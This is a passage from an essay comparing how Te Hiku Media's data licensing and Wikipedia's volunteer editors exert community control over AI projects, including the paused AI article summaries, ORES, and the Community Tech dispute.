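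Te Hiku also cannot stop companies from training models on te reo from other sources. OpenAI trained its speech-recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Te Hiku evaluated the model in an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. According to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, the essay shows that such a model raises questions about data sovereignty and "technology imperialism". A licence binds only people who need something from the licensor. If a teacher posts her te reo lessons online and a company trains a model on them, Te Hiku has no contract with either.

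A company that wants Māori help can find other partners. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, July 2026) reported that Google had worked with the Māori Language Commission to improve the pronunciation of place names. Drivers throughout New Zealand will hear the names said more accurately, which a regional broadcaster could hardly have achieved alone. But Google controls the product, and *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) notes that Google Maps has only one generic voice.

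A month earlier, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) had reported that Māori experts warned AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections. The law would have to provide protection against companies that never ask Te Hiku for anything.

### The summaries that Wikipedia's editors stopped

The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, hosts Wikipedia and employs engineers who develop its software, while volunteers write and check the articles. The Foundation wanted to add short summaries to articles because many are long and use language far above the average adult's reading level. It also feared losing readers. MediaWiki's *Reader Experiments*, a later page about the Foundation's plans, links chatbots and social media to a fall in the share of the world's population that uses Wikipedia.

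MediaWiki's *Simple Article Summaries* describes how the idea developed. At a conference in August 2024, editors saw promise in using AI to rework existing articles but said they wanted some control over the results. Eight people then tried a prototype, and most responses were favourable. In December the Foundation showed summaries to people who had installed a browser extension for testing new features. The extension displayed summaries 10,198 times, and users opened them 825 times. About 76 of the 101 answers to "Was this useful?" were yes.

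These results only weakly supported a wider trial. People who install experimental extensions probably like new features more than most readers do, and only about one opening in eight produced an answer. Readers may also find a summary useful without noticing its mistakes. Editors who checked the summaries found inaccuracies and promotional wording, according to *Happy 7 millionth!* (Soni, Robertsky and colleagues, 2025) in The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia editors write.

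On 2 June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week trial on the mobile site, in which a small share of readers could choose to see summaries. It also planned to survey editors of four language editions about how they would like to add, remove and check the summaries. The plan mentioned finding out whether editors wanted the feature, but the survey was scheduled for the same month as the trial, so editors would have been discussing how to moderate summaries that readers could already see.

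Dozens of editors objected. One told the Foundation that the trial would do "immediate and irreversible harm" to Wikipedia's readers and reputation, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*, and two simply wrote "Yuck". One editor argued that human editors also make mistakes and have biases, but thousands of them correct one another, whereas an AI summary would put a single unreliable author's text in the most prominent place on the page, where nobody else could edit it.

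The Foundation paused the trial within a day, according to 404 Media, while Soni and colleagues counted 11 days of discussion. A project manager conceded that the Foundation could have introduced the idea better and said it had no plans for summaries without editors' involvement. But heise online's *Wikipedia* noted that the Foundation did not abandon the project and may resume it.

### Where the editors' leverage comes from

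The Foundation controls the servers, so it could have gone ahead, and it had overridden editors before. In an earlier dispute over a full-screen image viewer, some administrators (volunteers with extra technical powers) tried to hide the feature by changing the site's scripts. The Foundation responded with "superprotect", a lock that let only its staff edit protected pages (Mitchsavl, Datta and HaeB, 2026, *Community Tech team is disbanded, controversy erupts*).

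But the summaries depended on editors, because the design labelled each one "unverified" until an editor had checked it. English Wikipedia passed seven million articles in May 2025. At two minutes per summary, checking one for every article would take about 233,000 hours, or more than 110 people working full time for a year. The Foundation would have had to pay for that work, publish the summaries unchecked, or persuade editors who were calling them a terrible idea to check them.

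An earlier AI system gave volunteers a much larger part from the start. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) describes a service that scores edits by how likely they are to damage an article. Previously, the same engineers had usually chosen the training data, built the model and written the program that acted on its predictions. ORES separated these tasks. Volunteers in different language communities labelled sample edits as damaging or harmless, and as honest or malicious. Other volunteers wrote tools that used the scores, and could set the score at which their tool reacted.

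Volunteers also found faults in the models. On Italian Wikipedia, they collected false alarms on a public page and noticed that many involved the word "ha", which means "has" in Italian but which the model had treated as informal laughter. The developers could then correct the list of informal words. Only people who read Italian would easily have spotted the problem, and the volunteers had a place to report it and, because they used the scores, a reason to do so.

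Volunteer editors could shape ORES without a formal right to do so, because it depended on their labels and their willingness to use its scores. A company can replace the paid workers who label its data, but the Foundation would find it much harder to replace volunteers who know a language, its sources and how its local vandals behave. The summaries came from a ready-made language model, so the Foundation didn't need editors until there was text to check.

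Volunteer editors also run programs that undo vandalism and filters that catch bad edits before they appear, and they could withdraw these as well as their writing. *Wikipedia Workers in the UK Move to Unionise Amid Feud Over Sackings* (Sheera, 2026) quotes an editor who, in a later dispute, urged others to switch them off: "Let the vandals in if that's what it takes." This would quickly put pressure on the Foundation, but readers would see the damaged articles.

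### What has changed since the pause

Editors already had authority over the text of articles, and they have since used it to restrict AI. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors made it easier to delete articles that a language model had apparently written. In March 2026, they banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copyediting and translation (*Information Age*, "Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles"). Wikimedia Australia told *Information Age* that it neither develops nor enforces editorial policy, so the rule belongs to the editors.

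The ban may not cover the summaries, because it governs what editors put into articles, and the Foundation planned to display its summaries above the articles as a software feature. Editors at the time opened a formal discussion of what the community should say about the Foundation's AI development. None of the changes announced since then gives them a veto over a new feature. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers*, the Foundation's AI strategy concentrates on reducing volunteers' workload.

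A dispute in 2026 showed how little influence editors have over decisions that don't depend on their work. From 2015 they had voted each year on technical improvements, and the Foundation's Community Tech engineers worked on the most popular ones. In 2024, despite volunteers' objections, the Foundation replaced the yearly vote with a list that stayed open all year.

| | Yearly vote, 2023 | Open list, from 2024 |
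|---|---|---|
| What editors voted on | Individual wishes | Groups of wishes that staff had put together |
| Editors taking part | 1,439 | 439 |
| Most votes for one item | 240 | 43 |

On 20 May 2026 the Foundation announced that it was disbanding the team. The Foundation's leaders had decided this the previous September without consulting editors. Some editors suspected the leaders of wanting to weaken a new staff union. The Foundation denied this, and the union said it did not know the motive. More than 1,000 editors pledged to take collective action, including a strike, if the union asked. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *Community Tech development team disbanded*, ranked the pledge as the second most supported petition in English Wikipedia's history.

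The Foundation did not bring the team back, and three of the team's six members lost their jobs, but it agreed to restore the yearly vote. The first is due from 8 to 24 January 2027, according to *Community Wishlist rebooted, a new pie chart tool* (Mitchsavl and Headbomb, 2026). Staff will rank the wishes by votes and then decide which ones to work on, so the vote is advisory. The Foundation's American staff have since voted to join the CWA union, which can bargain for employees but does not represent volunteers.

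The summaries were also easier to give up than a reorganisation that managers had been planning for eight months, and the summaries had attracted bad press. So the leverage editors have through their labour may explain only part of the difference. But the trial would have created work that editors could refuse to do. Closing a team required nothing from them, so they could only threaten to stop doing other work.

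### Owning the data and withholding the work

Te Hiku can refuse a request before anyone uses its recordings. Wikipedia's editors cannot refuse requests to use their articles, because they publish them under a licence that lets anyone who gives credit reuse the text. AI companies have already trained models on the articles. If the editors went on strike, those companies would lose future corrections and new articles, but nothing would be removed from their existing models.

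The open licence allows editors to copy the articles to another site and continue there, though they would need servers, money and readers. A less drastic option is to build the missing software elsewhere. After the Community Tech team closed, Wiki Project Med, a separate volunteer-led organisation, began planning to work on some of the wishes and hired a former Foundation engineer part-time.

Te Hiku has a firmer right to refuse, but it is a small organisation that depends on grants. Even if it alone refused to share its recordings, a company would have to find other speech of similar quality. Wikipedia's editors have no comparable right, and their power depends on many of them acting together. If only ten stopped work over the summaries, others would soon fill the gap.

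### Who counts as the community

Community control is democratic only if the people affected have a fair share in it. Five iwi in the Far North own Te Hiku and can hold it to account, but people speak and learn te reo throughout New Zealand. A learner in Wellington from another iwi may have given seven minutes of speech to Kōrero Māori without having any say in who runs Te Hiku. She has to rely on its promise to use her voice for the language.

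A speech model trained mostly on northern Māori speakers might make more errors with other dialects, or teach northern pronunciation to children from other regions. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato has led a project to create a synthetic voice for his own region, and 1News' *'What is real?'* (2025) quotes him on giving each iwi a way to provide its own voice. He decided not to release the model publicly. Katipa, whose voice it reproduces, affiliates with three iwi, and Keegan is discussing with those iwi how they could take over guardianship of the model from the university.

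This brings the decision closer to the people whose dialect it is, but someone still has to speak for each iwi. Elders whose voices survive only in an archive cannot be asked, and their descendants may disagree. Smaller communities also have fewer resources. Keegan's team relied on Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, to donate a year of hosting and computing power.

Wikipedia is much more open, since almost anyone can edit and join a discussion, but a small group does most of the talking. KQED's *Staff of San Francisco-Based Wikipedia Demand Union Recognition, Raise Concerns Over AI* (2026) reports that 1,190 of nearly 280,000 volunteers signed the strike pledge. These signers were about 0.4% of the volunteers, but they had made more than 17.5 million edits, an average of nearly 15,000 each, so they could cause disruption far out of proportion to their number. The proposal that led the Foundation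 to restore the yearly vote had only 30 supporters.

One reason to give active editors more influence is that they know the rules and will have to deal with the results. Another is that one vote per account would encourage people to create fake accounts. But this arrangement also favours those with free time and large communities behind them. In the yearly vote, English Wikipedia and the image library Wikimedia Commons often outvoted smaller projects, and in 2020 the Community Tech team held a special round for projects such as Wiktionary.

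Readers have the least say. Wikipedia gets around 508 million page views a day, but most readers will never visit the technical noticeboard where editors rejected the summaries. The feature was meant for people who find the articles too hard, and they are unlikely to join a long written argument about it. Editors were protecting these readers from errors they might not notice, but also making the decision on their behalf.

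Editors disagree about how well they understand other people's needs. In the comments under Bluerasberry and colleagues' article, one experienced editor wanted the Foundation to treat volunteers as experts, because it kept building features they had warned would fail. Another replied that veterans know what they themselves want, but that this may be irrelevant to newcomers. Both could be right about different decisions. Editors can judge well whether a summary is accurate, but the Foundation could only find out whether struggling readers need one by asking them and showing them the mistakes that editors had found.
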